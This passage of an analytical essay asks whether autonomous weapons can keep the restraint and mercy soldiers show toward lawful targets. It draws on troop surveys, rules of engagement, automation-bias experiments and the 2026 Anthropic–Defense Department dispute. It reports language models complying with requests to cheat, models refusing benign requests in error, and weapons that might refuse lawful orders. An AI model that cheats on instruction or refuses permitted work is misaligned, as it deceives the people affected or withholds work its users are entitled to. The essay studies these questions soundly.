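Unlike the other quantities, which are matters of fact, w is a moral question that data cannot settle. Someone who thinks that every life counts equally, even in war, sets it at 1. Someone who thinks that people fighting for an unjust cause have lost most of their claim to life may set it near zero, in which case even frequent mercy cannot make up for a few civilian deaths.

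### Abuse among American troops in Iraq

Most of the evidence about E in this debate comes from one survey of American troops, the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). An army team anonymously surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between late August and early October 2006. The survey was mainly about mental health, but at commanders' request it included questions on ethics for the first time.

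According to *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), about 10 percent of the troops reported mistreating non-combatants by unnecessarily damaging Iraqi property or hitting or kicking someone. Soldiers who were very angry, had been through heavy combat or screened positive for a mental-health problem were nearly twice as likely to report this. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) lists the soldiers' answers separately. Thirteen percent reported needlessly damaging property, 6 percent reported hitting or kicking a non-combatant, and 37 percent reported insulting or cursing at one.

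The roboticist Ronald Arkin quotes further findings from the survey in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information about insurgents, and 17 percent thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents.

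The best-known figures are about whether troops would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. In Arkin's version, 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of Marines did not agree that they would, so 55 and 40 percent did. Warner and colleagues put the soldiers' figure at 44 percent instead of 55. The two sources differ by a similar amount on needless destruction of property (31 percent against 43), so a single misprint does not explain the gap. Some of those who did not agree may have been undecided, but *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, says they "would not report" such an act. It also changes the victim from a non-combatant to an "innocent combatant".

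The survey supports the symmetry objection in a general way, because it found anger and contempt for civilians in an army that trains its soldiers in the law. But it cannot be used to estimate E, because its figures cover blows, damaged property and attitudes but not wrongful killings. The sample was also not typical, since officials told the Associated Press that they had chosen the units exposed to the most combat.

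The answers about reporting suggest that official records leave out many abuses, just as they often leave out acts of mercy. An official panel quoted by Time listed possible reasons why abuses go unreported, including loyalty to comrades, fear for one's career and a belief that the act was justified.

The amount of cruelty can change, however. After a second survey in 2007 found similar levels of misconduct, the American general in charge of central Iraq ordered ethics training for all his soldiers. Their own leaders showed them clips from war films such as *Platoon* and discussed the clips with them for 60 to 90 minutes. Warner and colleagues compared survey answers from 397 soldiers in one brigade before the training with answers from 421 about three months after it. The share who reported needlessly damaging property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 percent, and the share willing to report a comrade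 for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 percent.

If training reduced wrongful killings by the same proportion as it seems to have reduced property damage, the soldiers in the worked example would wrongly kill about 4 people, the same number as the machine. That estimate is optimistic because there was no untrained brigade for comparison, the two groups answered at different stages of a 15-month deployment, and soldiers who had just taken the course knew which answers their leaders wanted. The strongest predictor of misconduct was also combat exposure, which an hour of film clips does not reduce.

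Zając also concedes that soldiers who show mercy to armed enemies are more likely to treat civilians and prisoners decently, and that troops who never showed mercy would probably not obey IHL either. If he is right, mercy and cruelty do not increase together, contrary to what the symmetry objection might suggest, and an army that trained its soldiers not to show mercy could end up with more murders. But Zając points out that this link holds for people, and that a machine could obey the law without being merciful.

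### Arkin's case for machines

Arkin expects autonomous weapons to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. He thinks it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to obey the law of war amid the horror of battle, even after training. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait in situations where a frightened soldier would shoot. It also does not get angry, as a soldier might when a friend dies. It could have better sensors than human eyes and ears and combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Arkin also hopes that robots would not ignore evidence that contradicts expectations, a habit he thinks contributed to the *Vincennes* disaster. A robot working alongside soldiers could report their abuses, which matters if half of soldiers would not report each other.

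These are good reasons to expect fewer crimes of fear and rage, but weaker reasons to expect fewer crimes that begin with an order. Arkin lists unclear orders, pressure for a high body count and the belief that killing civilians will help win the war among the causes of atrocity. A training scenario in Marine Corps University's *Discussion Material for Small Unit Leaders* (2008) combines anger with a bad order. A bomb kills one Marine and wounds three others, and shots follow from somewhere nearby. A furious officer shouts at a squad leader to "clear out those shooters". The squad guesses which house the shots came from, attacks it with grenades and rifles, and kills a woman and two small children. A machine in the squad's place would not have been angry, but it would have taken its instructions from the same furious officer.

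Arkin also had a particular kind of machine in mind. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, which defends his approach, explains that his design prevents the weapon from firing if any programmed rule is unmet or if there is doubt. Such a machine would not have attacked the hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that American forces hit in 2015, if someone had entered the hospital's coordinates. But another army could make firing the default. Arkin objected to systems that learn their behaviour from data, because operators cannot reliably predict what such systems will do. Many of today's most capable AI systems learn this way, so his confidence does not necessarily apply to them.

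His case barely addresses S. He wants machines to save civilians, ideally without making the force less effective at its mission, and a robot that let lawful targets go would make it less effective. He even lists not firing among human failings, citing Marshall's dubious claim that most soldiers did not fire. By both standards, a robot that removed all discretionary restraint would be an improvement.

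In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin suggested that there may be a moral imperative to use machines that comply with IHL better than soldiers do. But he wanted them to work alongside soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations. He did not expect such machines soon, and he supported a moratorium until they could meet international standards.

### Failures of compassion and failures of perception

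Heller argues that anyone who credits soldiers with compassion should also count the times when they fail to show it and deliberately kill a civilian. He is almost certain that these failures are far more common than acts of compassion. As evidence, he cites a list of 20 places where perpetrators were intentionally killing more than 1,000 civilians a year.

The demand is fair, but the list measures the wrong thing. Many massacres are the policy of a government or an armed group, and replacing its soldiers with machines would not change the policy. Heller replies that engineers could program a weapon not to attack anyone it identifies as a civilian, whatever its commander orders. They could, but a government planning a massacre would not buy that weapon. E should include only killings that soldiers commit against the wishes of a state that would have used law-abiding machines in their place.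 These may still outnumber acts of mercy, but a list of massacres cannot show whether they do.

Most civilian deaths may have little to do with compassion. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan. A compassionate soldier can still mistake a farmer for a fighter. If these estimates are roughly right, E depends more on how accurately soldiers and machines tell civilians from fighters than on compassion.

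In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller collect evidence that soldiers often misidentify what they see. During the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 24 percent of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and infantry fighting vehicles lost. Those shares are so high partly because Iraqi forces did so little damage. But American troops did not intend to kill each other, so the incidents mostly reflect error. Trabucco and Heller also describe experiments in which people holding a gun were more likely to think that someone else was holding one.

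In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes such an error first-hand. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, and had been fighting for twenty hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

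He grants that the outcome might have been different if software had combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But he wants people to keep the decision to kill in close ground combat, where a child crouching by the road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He thinks a soldier can judge what the child is doing, while a machine only compares the image with patterns it has learned.

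The mistake is poor evidence for that conclusion. Elite soldiers with good optics, air support and radio intercepts used the kind of judgment Ramos wants to protect, and they still got it wrong. His argument therefore depends on machines remaining worse than people at interpreting such scenes, which could change as machines improve. His experience better supports giving soldiers a machine that can warn them before they fire.

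### What a spared enemy does later

Zając thinks that c is usually high enough to make mercy harmful. His main example is from 1865, when Grant saw Confederates fleeing Richmond across a bridge and chose not to bring up his artillery, because he "had not the heart" to fire on so many defeated men. Over the following week, the troops he had spared fought his men in some of the most desperate combat of the war. Grant kept worrying that they would get away and become a guerrilla force. Zając credits great effort, luck and other people's decisions with preventing this.

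Grant at least knew the wider military situation and could estimate the risk, which a private who lets an enemy go usually cannot do. Zając therefore expects acts of mercy by low-ranking soldiers, the people machines would replace, to do more harm than good on average. He assumes their side has a good cause, and adds that if it does not, they should not be fighting at all.

Heller similarly argues that mercy is harmless only while it is rare, because an army whose soldiers often refuse to kill will lose, which is bad if that army is resisting aggression. He also notes that the German whom Trevelyan's men spared at Anzio could have gone on to murder prisoners or Jews.

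These arguments give good reason to think that c is often above zero, but sparing someone does harm on balance only if c is greater than w. Suppose two armies of 100,000 each lose 10,000 soldiers to the other. The average soldier then kills 0.1 enemy soldiers during the war and has a 90 percent chance of surviving. Sparing one enemy therefore saves about 0.9 of a life on average and leads to about 0.1 deaths among the sparing soldier's comrades. Even if, as Zając could reply, a comrade defending his country matters more than an invader, mercy would do more harm than good in this example only if the invader's life counted for less than about a ninth of the comrade's. The calculation leaves out civilian victims and any effect on who wins, so it does not prove that mercy is usually beneficial, but it does show that the danger to comrades is not enough to prove that mercy is usually harmful.

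Mercy can also reduce later deaths, which would make c negative. Zając accepts that sparing an enemy in the First World War, which he regards as unjust on both sides, could help a local truce develop and so protect the soldier's own comrades.

He makes further exceptions for people who fight against their will. The more an enemy state coerces its conscripts, the stronger the reason to spare them, although he thinks this reason is limited because their opponents may be just as innocent. Child soldiers are wholly innocent, and so are "slave soldiers", who fight because someone has credibly threatened to kill them and their families. He puts many Islamic State recruits and most North Korean troops in this category. In the formula, w for these people should be close to 1.

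Zając does not think these exceptions justify a ban on autonomous weapons. He thinks such fighters are too few to outweigh the lives that machines could save, and that suitable rules of engagement could protect many of them. He also predicts that machines would make untrained conscripts and children useless in battle, so commanders would stop sending them, just as the machine gun ended cavalry charges. But generals in the First World War sent infantry, many of them conscripts, against machine guns for years. A commander willing to force children to fight may not be deterred by the prospect of losing them.

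His argument also creates a problem for his own side of the debate, because replacing soldiers with machines would make mercy less dangerous while removing the people who might have shown it. He says mercy is dangerous because comrades bear the risk, but an army that sends machines to the front has fewer comrades there to endanger. He recognises this for child soldiers, whom such an army could go to much greater lengths to capture alive, and the same is true of adults.

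### Changing the numbers

The result of the worked example is sensitive to figures that nobody knows. Each row below changes only one of the example's assumptions. The last row counts a dead soldier on one's own side as equal to a dead civilian.

| Change to the example | Extra lives lost with soldiers (E) | Extra fighters spared (S) | w must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 50 | 0.12 + c |
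| Soldiers spare 5 lawful targets, not 50 | 6 | 5 | 1.20 + c |
| Soldiers wrongly kill 40 protected people, not 10 | 36 | 50 | 0.72 + c |
| Machine wrongly kills 9 protected people, not 4 | 1 | 50 | 0.02 + c |
| Machine cautiously holds fire on 20 lawful targets | 6 | 30 | 0.20 + c |
| Ten soldiers die whom a machine could have replaced | 16 | 50 | 0.32 + c |

If soldiers spare only 5 people in 1,000, their discretion does more harm than it prevents, even if a fighter's life counts as much as a civilian's, unless mercy also prevents later deaths. Historical sources cannot rule out a rate that low, or one ten times higher. The row with the cautious machine matters because Arkin's robot would hold fire when in doubt, and so would let some fighters go.

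Researchers could gather better evidence about E. Trabucco and Heller found no systematic comparison of how well soldiers and machines comply with IHL, so they proposed one. Researchers would break each legal rule into the mental tasks it requires, then measure how well soldiers and machines perform each task and how much each could improve. One test case is a group of women cutting grass with metal sickles in a place where the enemy has attacked before. An attacker has to recognise that their clothes are civilian, that they are farming and that their tools are not rifles. Such trials would measure mistakes, but not how often soldiers spare people they know to be fighters, or what those fighters do afterwards.

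The example also assumes that an army must choose between soldiers alone and machines alone. Arkin wanted machines to work alongside soldiers, and Ramos wants them to inform a person's decision. Suppose the machine proposes each attack and a person can only cancel it. If that person cancels attacks on the same 50 lawful targets and catches none of the machine's 4 mistakes, 954 people die, fewer than with soldiers or the machine alone. This arrangement would largely answer the symmetry objection, because someone who can only cancel attacks cannot start one out of anger. But it saves those lives only if a person reviewing a machine's proposal cancels as often as a soldier would have held fire.

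## Whether restraint can be written into a standard for machines

If machines held fire as readily as soldiers do, an army could replace its soldiers with machines and still spare as many lives. According to premise 4, this will not happen by default, because a system held only to an outcome standard will not show restraint. Premise 5 is that governments cannot fix the problem by writing restraint into the standard.

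### What a machine tuned for missions does

Engineers could tune a weapon to complete as many missions as it can within the law, giving each attack on a lawful target a military value v and a penalty k for ammunition, fuel and the risk of revealing a position. The weapon would then score highest by attacking whenever v > k. A soldier reluctant to kill behaves as if there were a further penalty m, and attacks only when v > k + m. If the engineers leave m out, the weapon attacks people the soldier would spare, those for whom v falls between k and k + m. Orwell's half-dressed runner was probably one of these people, because he seemed to be carrying a message, which made him worth stopping, and a bullet costs almost nothing.

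A developer can also tune a weapon to attack more targets until its mistakes reach the standard's limit. For example, a weapon set to fire only at 95 percent certainty might attack 800 of 900 lawful targets and 2 of 100 civilians. At 80 percent certainty, it might attack 890 lawful targets and 10 civilians. If the standard allows unlawful attacks in 1 percent of the 1,000 encounters, both settings pass, and a developer paid for completed missions will choose 80 percent.

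This could plausibly lead to the future that Shany and Shereshevsky fear, in which armies use all the force the law permits. They also cite a concern that software for finding targets could multiply the number of people an army can attack. Many lawful targets have always escaped attack because soldiers did not know where to find them.

However, the result depends on what the army counts as success. If killing a fighter turns his village against the army, v may be negative even though the attack is lawful. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people command machines by setting out an operation's purpose, method and intended result, much as officers do with subordinates. A machine that could follow such guidance might leave alone a fighter whose death would not serve the purpose. But it would hold back only for the commander's reasons, and by the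 paper's own assessment, machines can meet several principles of this style of command only in some contexts.

The requirements that armies set are therefore important evidence. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) complains that work on responsible military AI largely focuses on whether systems comply with IHL and other legal requirements. She warns that this can erode ethical thinking, because not everything lawful is ethical. If she is right about the field, few people are asking engineers to assign a value to m.

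### The speed-limit experiment

An experiment with traffic law shows how leniency can disappear when people turn a rule into a program. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog and three academics from West Point, the US military academy, presented it in April 2013 as *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, they recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and gave the data to 52 programmers. Each worked alone on a program to count speeding violations and issue mock tickets.

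Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) adds that the programmers were computer science students who had two weeks. The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law". A second group also got a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked, and a third group got the same specification and an in-person explanation of it.

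For the same drive, the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Under the most literal approach, the driver could have received more than 500 tickets in an hour, on a route with at most two police cars on any given day. The programmers had to decide whether a long stretch of speeding was one offence or hundreds, and what to do about hills, which pushed the car over the limit even when the driver had set the cruise control exactly at the limit. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes another choice, between punishing every violation, as the letter of the law allows, and tolerating minor ones in keeping with its intent.

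Police officers usually ignore drivers who are a few miles per hour over the limit. The law doesn't tell them to, and its drafters didn't need to write this leniency down because no police force could catch everyone. A program that applies the law literally removes the leniency without anyone deciding to. The drafters of the law of war may have relied on human limits in the same way, so the experiment is good support for premise 4. It is not direct evidence about weapons, because the students had no reason to maximise tickets and a mock fine is a trivial harm.

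The experiment gives less support to premise 5. Some programs issued no tickets, and a programmer can add a tolerance of 10 miles per hour in a line of code. But she cannot easily program the judgment of an officer who lets a father racing to hospital at 30 over the limit go and then stops someone doing 5 over outside a school. Hartzog told Ars Technica that in an automated system all the enforcement has to be programmed in beforehand, so "you have to be able to predict different circumstances".

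### Stricter rules of engagement

The military equivalent of that tolerance is a rule of engagement, an order that sets out when troops may use force and is often stricter than the law. NATO forces in Afghanistan tried stricter rules on a large scale in 2009 and 2010 under a policy that became known as "courageous restraint".

In May 2009, US aircraft bombed the village of Garani during a long firefight, killing at least 26 civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009) reports that US Central Command found the strikes lawful but recommended tactics that would treat avoiding civilian casualties as a basic part of success when there was no direct or imminent threat. General Stanley McChrystal, who took command in June, soon issued a directive that limited air strikes on residential compounds. His reasons were largely strategic. The U.S. Air Force's *Directive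 re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* quotes his warning against "winning tactical victories, but suffering strategic defeats" by causing civilian casualties.

A machine could follow an order like this and would need only new software to do so, whereas McChrystal wrote that his directive required a "cultural shift" among his troops. But he left the directive general because, officials explained, nobody could foresee every situation. He relied on commanders at every level to understand its intent and left them free to protect troops in direct combat. Someone writing the same order for a machine would have to specify much more of what he left to the commanders' judgment.

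The policy mainly protected civilians. It did not require soldiers to pity Taliban fighters, although it made a fighter in a family compound less likely to be bombed. An order that protected fighters for their own sake would be harder to defend to the troops, since even this one was unpopular.

In the spring of 2010 the British general Nick Carter proposed rewarding soldiers for courageous restraint, according to Fox News' *NATO explores way to award soldiers for not killing innocent Afghans*. Snopes (2010) found that NATO soon shelved the idea and nobody received a medal for it. By the summer, some soldiers were complaining that they had to fight with one hand tied behind their backs. After the deadliest month of the war for NATO troops, the deputy commander, Nick Parker, conceded in an interview quoted in Truthdig's *'Courageous Restraint' Questioned* that "in some areas we have over-corrected".

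McChrystal's successor, General David Petraeus, issued his own version in August 2010. The unclassified part, which CENTCOM published, still emphasized protecting the population and reported that coalition forces were causing fewer civilian casualties. It also barred subordinate commanders from tightening the rules further without Petraeus's approval, which limited how much restraint they could impose. Petraeus revised the directive in July 2011, and ISAF (2011), the NATO force in Afghanistan, announced in November that General John Allen had replaced it with one bearing "his own personal stamp". The force had worked under at least four versions in under two and a half years.

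Since 2025 the US government has withdrawn restraint more openly. CBS News reported in February 2025 that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had eased the limits on air strikes and special-operations raids outside conventional battlefields. That September he told generals and admirals that US forces "don't fight with stupid rules of engagement". None of this changed IHL, because he was objecting to limits the United States had placed on itself.

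When a government loosens its rules, its soldiers are allowed to attack more people but often do not have to. A pilot who would have spared a man under the old rules can still spare him under the new ones, unless ordered to strike. A machine tuned to attack every target its rules allow would start attacking the newly permitted ones as soon as it received the update. Its restraint would depend entirely on the people who write its rules, whereas soldiers can still hold back after the rules are loosened.

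### Demanding more certainty than the law does

A standard could forbid a machine to fire unless its confidence in identifying the target is very high, say 95 percent where the law would accept 80. The machine would then hold fire at 90 percent, as a cautious soldier would, and regulators could test its compliance in trials.

They would have to be careful about what the percentage means. Suppose a machine correctly recognises 95 percent of fighters and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilians. In a town where half of the people it sees are fighters, someone it flags is a fighter with probability 95 percent. But where only one person in 50 is a fighter, the probability is:

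(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28

The same machine would now be wrong about nearly three-quarters of the people it flagged. A threshold is therefore only as reliable as the army's estimate of how many fighters are present, which may be poor when a front line has just moved or a crowd is fleeing.

Even a well-measured threshold reproduces only the restraint that comes from doubt about whether a person is an enemy fighter. The German whom Graves saw in the bath was plainly an enemy soldier, so requiring certainty would not have saved him. A government that relied on a threshold to make up for lost mercy would also get less restraint as its sensors improved. If a future system could identify every fighter with 99.9 percent certainty, a 95 percent threshold would not spare any of them.

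### Testing machines against good soldiers

The most ambitious standard would require a machine to hold fire when good soldiers would. Examiners could show experienced soldiers recordings of lawful targets and note when they would decline to shoot, then test the machine on the same cases. Heyns's comparison of human and machine targeting, which he based on the Turing test, could work this way if the examiners scored restraint as well as compliance with IHL.

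Examiners could not score a machine only on how many people it spared, because one that cancelled attacks at random could spare just as many. They would have to check that it spared the right people, and soldiers disagree about who those are. Graves's sergeant shot a German whom Graves would not shoot. Examiners could settle for requiring the machine to spare anyone whom most of the soldiers would spare, but that would exclude private scruples like that of Lussu, who held fire when many of his comrades might not have.

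Restraint may also be too rare to test easily. If good soldiers spare one lawful target in 1,000, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen cases has a 37 percent chance of including none that they would spare. The examiners would need about 3,000 cases for a 95 percent chance of including at least one. They could add more cases in which mercy is likely, such as men bathing or carrying the wounded, but that would test only the kinds of mercy they had already thought of. A soldier watching a recording also isn't tired or frightened, and nobody will die if he is too generous.

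Engineers who train a machine by imitation must also decide which behaviour it should copy. Shany and Shereshevsky worry that a machine trained to behave like people might pick up their tendency to use too much force out of fear, revenge or hatred. Engineers could remove examples of cruelty from the training data, whereas nobody can edit a soldier's character in this way. Preferences about whom to spare would be harder to remove. If the soldiers in the data mostly spared people who looked like them, the machine could learn the same preference and apply it everywhere it was deployed at the same time.

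I expect a test like this would catch the worst machines, such as one that never spared anyone in a thousand scenes where nearly every soldier would have.

That would already improve on a standard that ignores restraint altogether, even if the machines that passed still fell short of a good soldier.

### Whether mercy by rule is still mercy

Shany and Shereshevsky's concession about machines that imitate human restraint affects their two arguments differently. Such a machine would no longer use all the force the law permits, which weakens their argument from the permissive structure of IHL. Their argument from choice might survive, because the machine would still be following a program when it held back.

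A machine can follow the rule "do not fire on people who are bathing" without having the concern for them that mercy requires, but the person who wrote the rule might have that concern. Members of a parliament can be merciful when they grant amnesty to a class of prisoners, even if they do not know any prisoner's name. A programmer who writes leniency into a weapon could be merciful in the same way. The bather survives whether a rule or a soldier spares him, so anyone who values restraint for the lives it saves should welcome the rule.

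The rule cannot cover situations its author did not imagine, though, and enemies could exploit it. If they learned that a weapon never fired on men holding up their trousers, more of them would do so to avoid being shot. Orwell could safely show mercy partly because nobody could have planned on it. An army could keep its merciful rules secret, but then outsiders could not check that the weapon had any.

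### Language-model agents

A language-model agent makes premise 5 harder to defend. Engineers would not need to list cases such as a soldier bathing or holding up his trousers, because they could instruct the agent in ordinary language to hold fire where a decent soldier would. The agent might then respond to a detail nobody had foreseen, which would also weaken the objection that a programmer cannot react to events after she has finished her work. However, the agent might not follow the instruction when its user wanted the attack.

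Some evidence comes from a study of cheating, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), in which Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people to report die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could hand the task to a machine and choose how far it should favour profit over accuracy, more than 80 percent cheated. In other experiments, people wrote instructions for either a human or a language model. Human agents complied with requests for outright cheating roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the time, while the models complied well over half the time, and some nearly always. Explicitly prohibiting the particular kind of cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

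The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and lying about dice is very different from killing, so these percentages do not predict what a current military system would do. The study also tested obedience to requests that were plainly wrong, whereas mercy means declining an attack that is permitted. Still, if an agent goes along with outright cheating, there is little reason to expect it to turn down a lawful attack. The result about profit and accuracy may matter more to armies. People who would not cheat themselves were willing to set a goal and let a machine cheat, and a commander could likewise ask for results without deciding to abandon restraint.

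### Weapons that refuse

Some people hope that autonomous weapons will refuse bad orders. Holland Michel's 2026 essay *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* defines such refusal as a system rejecting or departing from an instruction in order to stay aligned with a higher goal. For example, a weapon might decline to destroy a target because many civilians are nearby. Holland Michel notes that Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order, which implies that a weapon that could refuse would be less troubling.

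He thinks it would create a different problem, because someone whose weapon stops him from breaking the law has not chosen to obey it, so his conduct is neither quite compliance nor quite a violation. This is persuasive for an officer whose drone prevents a massacre he ordered, but less persuasive for one who never gives an unlawful order, because he still chooses to obey the law even if the drone would have stopped him otherwise. Preventing a massacre is also better for the civilians, whatever the officer's state of mind.

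In any case, refusals of this kind would not preserve discretionary restraint. A weapon that refuses only unlawful orders lowers P(A | N), the probability of attacking when an attack would break the law, but does not change the probability of attacking when an attack would be lawful. To spare a lawful target, it would have to refuse an order that its user was legally entitled to give.

Military users may treat such a refusal as a defect. If an army scores models by the share of lawful tasks they complete, a model that declines 5 percent out of something like mercy gets the same score as one that fails 5 percent through incompetence. The army would have some good reasons to object to refusals. A refusal during a firefight could get its soldiers killed, and models sometimes refuse in error, such as when they misclassify a medic's question about a wound as a request for help causing one.

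### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In early 2026 this became a public dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The department wanted the right to use AI systems for all lawful purposes. Anthropic, already one of its suppliers, insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would not give up these exceptions. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

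Amodei objected that current AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. This is different from the argument from restraint, because a sufficiently accurate machine would meet his objection even if it never spared anyone.

The department's demand is more relevant. Heyns gave no evidence about what buyers want, but the department, a major buyer, insisted that the law should be the only limit on use and was prepared to punish a supplier that wanted further limits. This is evidence for premise 4, although it concerns only one government and the terms of a contract. A buyer can demand the freedom to use a system for any lawful purpose and still order it to hold fire in a particular war.

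The department also has a reasonable case. Voters can remove a government but have no say over a company's executives, and it is not obvious that a supplier should decide how an army fights. Restraint that a company writes into its product may therefore lack authority. A government can write restraint into its own rules, but the next defense secretary can remove it. A treaty could bind governments for longer, but inspectors would struggle to enforce it, because the same weapon could run with or without this restraint, and an army could switch the instructions after the inspectors had left.

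## Which forms of human involvement leave room to decline

Restraint programmed into a machine lasts only as long as the people who control the machine want it to. The argument therefore relies on premise 6, that a human role in the decision preserves restraint. Armies can give a person at least four roles, and some of them preserve very little restraint.

A person may have to approve each attack before the machine carries it out. She may instead supervise a machine that attacks by itself unless she vetoes the attack. She may do no more than set limits before launch, such as where the weapon can search and what kinds of target it can attack. Or she may act on a decision-support system's recommendation, while people still plan and carry out the strike.

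### Four tests

To spare someone as Orwell did, a person has to see whom the attack would kill and have time to think about it. She also needs the authority to decline a lawful strike and some assurance that her superiors will not punish her for doing so. The British Reaper pilot who refused to fire on a man he took for a farmer met at least the first three conditions. He could watch the man, he had time to argue with the controller on the ground, and the strike could not go ahead without his consent.

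| Role | Sees whom the attack would kill | Has time to think | Has authority to decline a lawful strike | Can decline without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each attack | Yes, if she has a live picture | Depends on how many attacks the machine proposes | Yes, unless she has orders to approve | Depends on the army |
| Supervising with a veto | Often only briefly | Only until the machine fires | Only if she may veto for reasons other than error | Depends on the army |
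| Setting limits before launch | No | Yes | Only for whole categories of target | Depends on the army |
| Acting on a recommendation | Only if she looks beyond the file | Depends on how fast commanders want strikes | Yes, unless she has orders to strike | Depends on the army |

If the operator does nothing, a rule requiring her approval stops the attack, whereas a veto lets it go ahead. Suppose a machine proposes 60 attacks in an hour and she needs three minutes to consider each one, so she gets through 20 and declines one of them. If every attack needs her approval, 19 go ahead and 40 wait. If she has only a veto, 59 go ahead, including 40 that nobody has considered. Approval preserves much more restraint, provided that the army accepts the delay. If a commander tells her to decide on all 60 within the hour, she has one minute for each instead of the three she needs.

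A veto can still work when events move slowly. A drone that circles for hours could show its operator the man it is about to attack and wait a minute for an objection. A system defending a ship against missiles cannot wait, but its targets are mostly missiles rather than people, so there is less need for mercy.

Someone who sets limits before launch cannot know who will walk into the area, but she has time to exclude places such as a stretch of river where off-duty soldiers bathe. Like any mercy exercised through rules, her limits cover only the situations she thought of.

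The role hardly affects whether a person can decline without punishment, because an army can punish refusals in all four roles. But software may make refusals harder to disguise. A soldier who refused out of pity but says he was unsure of the target is less believable if the software identified the man with 98 percent confidence and logged the refusal.

### Whether a formal power is enough

Shany and Shereshevsky require less than these four tests do. They think decision support preserves the room to decline that autonomous weapons remove, because a person who receives a recommendation can always reject it. They assume for the sake of argument that operators defer heavily to such software, though they call this assumption questionable, and they give two reasons why their argument would still hold if it were true.

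Operators who defer to software may still be able to decline to fire, for two reasons. First, an officer who trusts the software presumably believes that it is better than she is at identifying lawful targets. Whether to spare a lawful target is a separate question, so she could accept all of the software's identifications and still hold fire. Second, Shany and Shereshevsky care about the formal ability to choose, however much pressure the chooser is under. Soldiers have always faced pressure from comrades and superiors, and courts still hold them responsible for war crimes. Shany and Shereshevsky add that the people under attack keep some hope of being spared while a soldier can still override the machine.

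They are right about mercy, since Orwell had no doubt that the runner was an enemy, but wrong about restraint that comes from doubt. The two Reaper crews who held fire did so because they questioned what they were seeing, and a crew that deferred to software on that question would have fired.

The comparison with war crimes is also of limited help here, because a court needs to know whether a soldier could have refused, while someone who values restraint for the lives it saves needs soldiers to actually refuse sometimes. Even someone who values the freedom to refuse for its own sake should want more than a formal power. Like a governor who throws away petitions unopened, an officer who approves names without looking at them has the power to refuse but never considers using it.

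### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Some people have the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify what they saw in a surveillance task, with help from a human or an AI adviser.

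In Shany and Shereshevsky's summary of the results, participants trusted a highly trained person more than a highly trained AI, but a less-trained AI more than a less-trained person. They also relied on AI more if they were familiar with it. Horowitz and Kahn describe that relationship as a curve in which people who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If the same holds for officers, a short introductory course could make their judgment worse.

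Shany and Shereshevsky also cite two studies in which people were wary of AI. Christopher Whyte found that decision-makers in cyber conflicts relied on AI more willingly when it assisted human intelligence-gathering than when it was the only basis for an operation. Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg found that national security experts were less likely to start military action when an AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had analysed it. Distrust of machines may therefore also produce some restraint, although this effect would presumably fade as the machines proved accurate.

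The experiment closest to a real decision to kill is more worrying. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had participants decide whether people in a simulation were enemy fighters or civilians, and whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, which made them much less accurate. They were not soldiers and nobody would die, so trained crews might reverse their decisions less often.

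None of these experiments measured mercy, because participants were identifying something or judging what the intelligence meant. A direct test of premise 6 would show operators people who are certainly enemy fighters, and compare how often they decline to attack targets they found themselves with how often they decline to attack targets that software recommended.

### Lavender

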